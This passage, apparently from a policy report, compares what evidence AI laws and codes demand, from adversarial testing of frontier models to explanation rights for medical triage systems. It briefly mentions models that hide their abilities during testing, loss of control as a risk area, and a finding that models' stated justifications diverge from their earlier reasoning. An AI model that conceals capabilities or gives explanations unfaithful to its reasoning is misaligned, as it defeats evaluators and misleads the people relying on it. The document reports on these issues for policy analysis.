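Both leading companies have since asked for rules that would bind their competitors too. In a June 2026 essay, which the California committee quotes at length, Amodei called for aviation-style regulation, under which a government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards. Qualified third parties would test models for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. In September, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. This would place the decision earlier than almost any of the laws do, and it could have covered dangers like the Hugging Face attack, which came from models still in development. Such a case would also be hard to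 write, since the developer has to argue about abilities the model does not have yet.

### The kinds of evidence that the rules accept

Regulators still give average accuracy a lot of weight when they assess AI medical devices, as long as the maker reports missed disease and false alarms separately. Accuracy is also prominent in the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how it measured this, but the Act sets no minimum. The provider must also make the system robust against errors and attempts at manipulation. How hard the provider has to search for failures will depend largely on technical standards, and for most uses no outsider will check the result before the system is sold.

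The clearest demands for worst-case evidence apply to the largest general-purpose models. The AI Act requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, and under the Code of Practice, testers should try as hard as realistic attackers would and allow for models that hide their abilities. The UN driving rules also go beyond typical cases, requiring the vehicle to respond properly in critical situations and when its own equipment fails. The Illinois and California laws require developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk, but mostly let them choose the tests.

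Laws that involve outsiders do not always require them to test the model. The Code of Practice asks for outside testing, but the Illinois auditor examines the company's compliance and does not have to attack the model. Under Anthropic's June proposal, which falls between the two, evaluators would get access to a company's most capable models and publish a review of its risk report, saying whether they disagreed with any of the report's main claims. The law would require their involvement, unlike that of the evaluators now embedded in the companies.

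Few rules require an account of reasoning, and those that do require it for the people who use a system or are subject to its decisions. The Cures Act exemption requires that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The AI Act gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A fluent explanation might satisfy either rule without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Henselmans and colleagues found that models' justifications often differ from their earlier reasoning. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to show that a model weighs considerations as people do, even for a system that ranks patients.

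The strictest testing therefore targets disasters that could kill many people at once. If a company builds the triage adviser on a frontier model, the model's developer may have to spend months checking whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. But the company selling the adviser could face a much lighter check on whether the adviser recognises an asthma attack.
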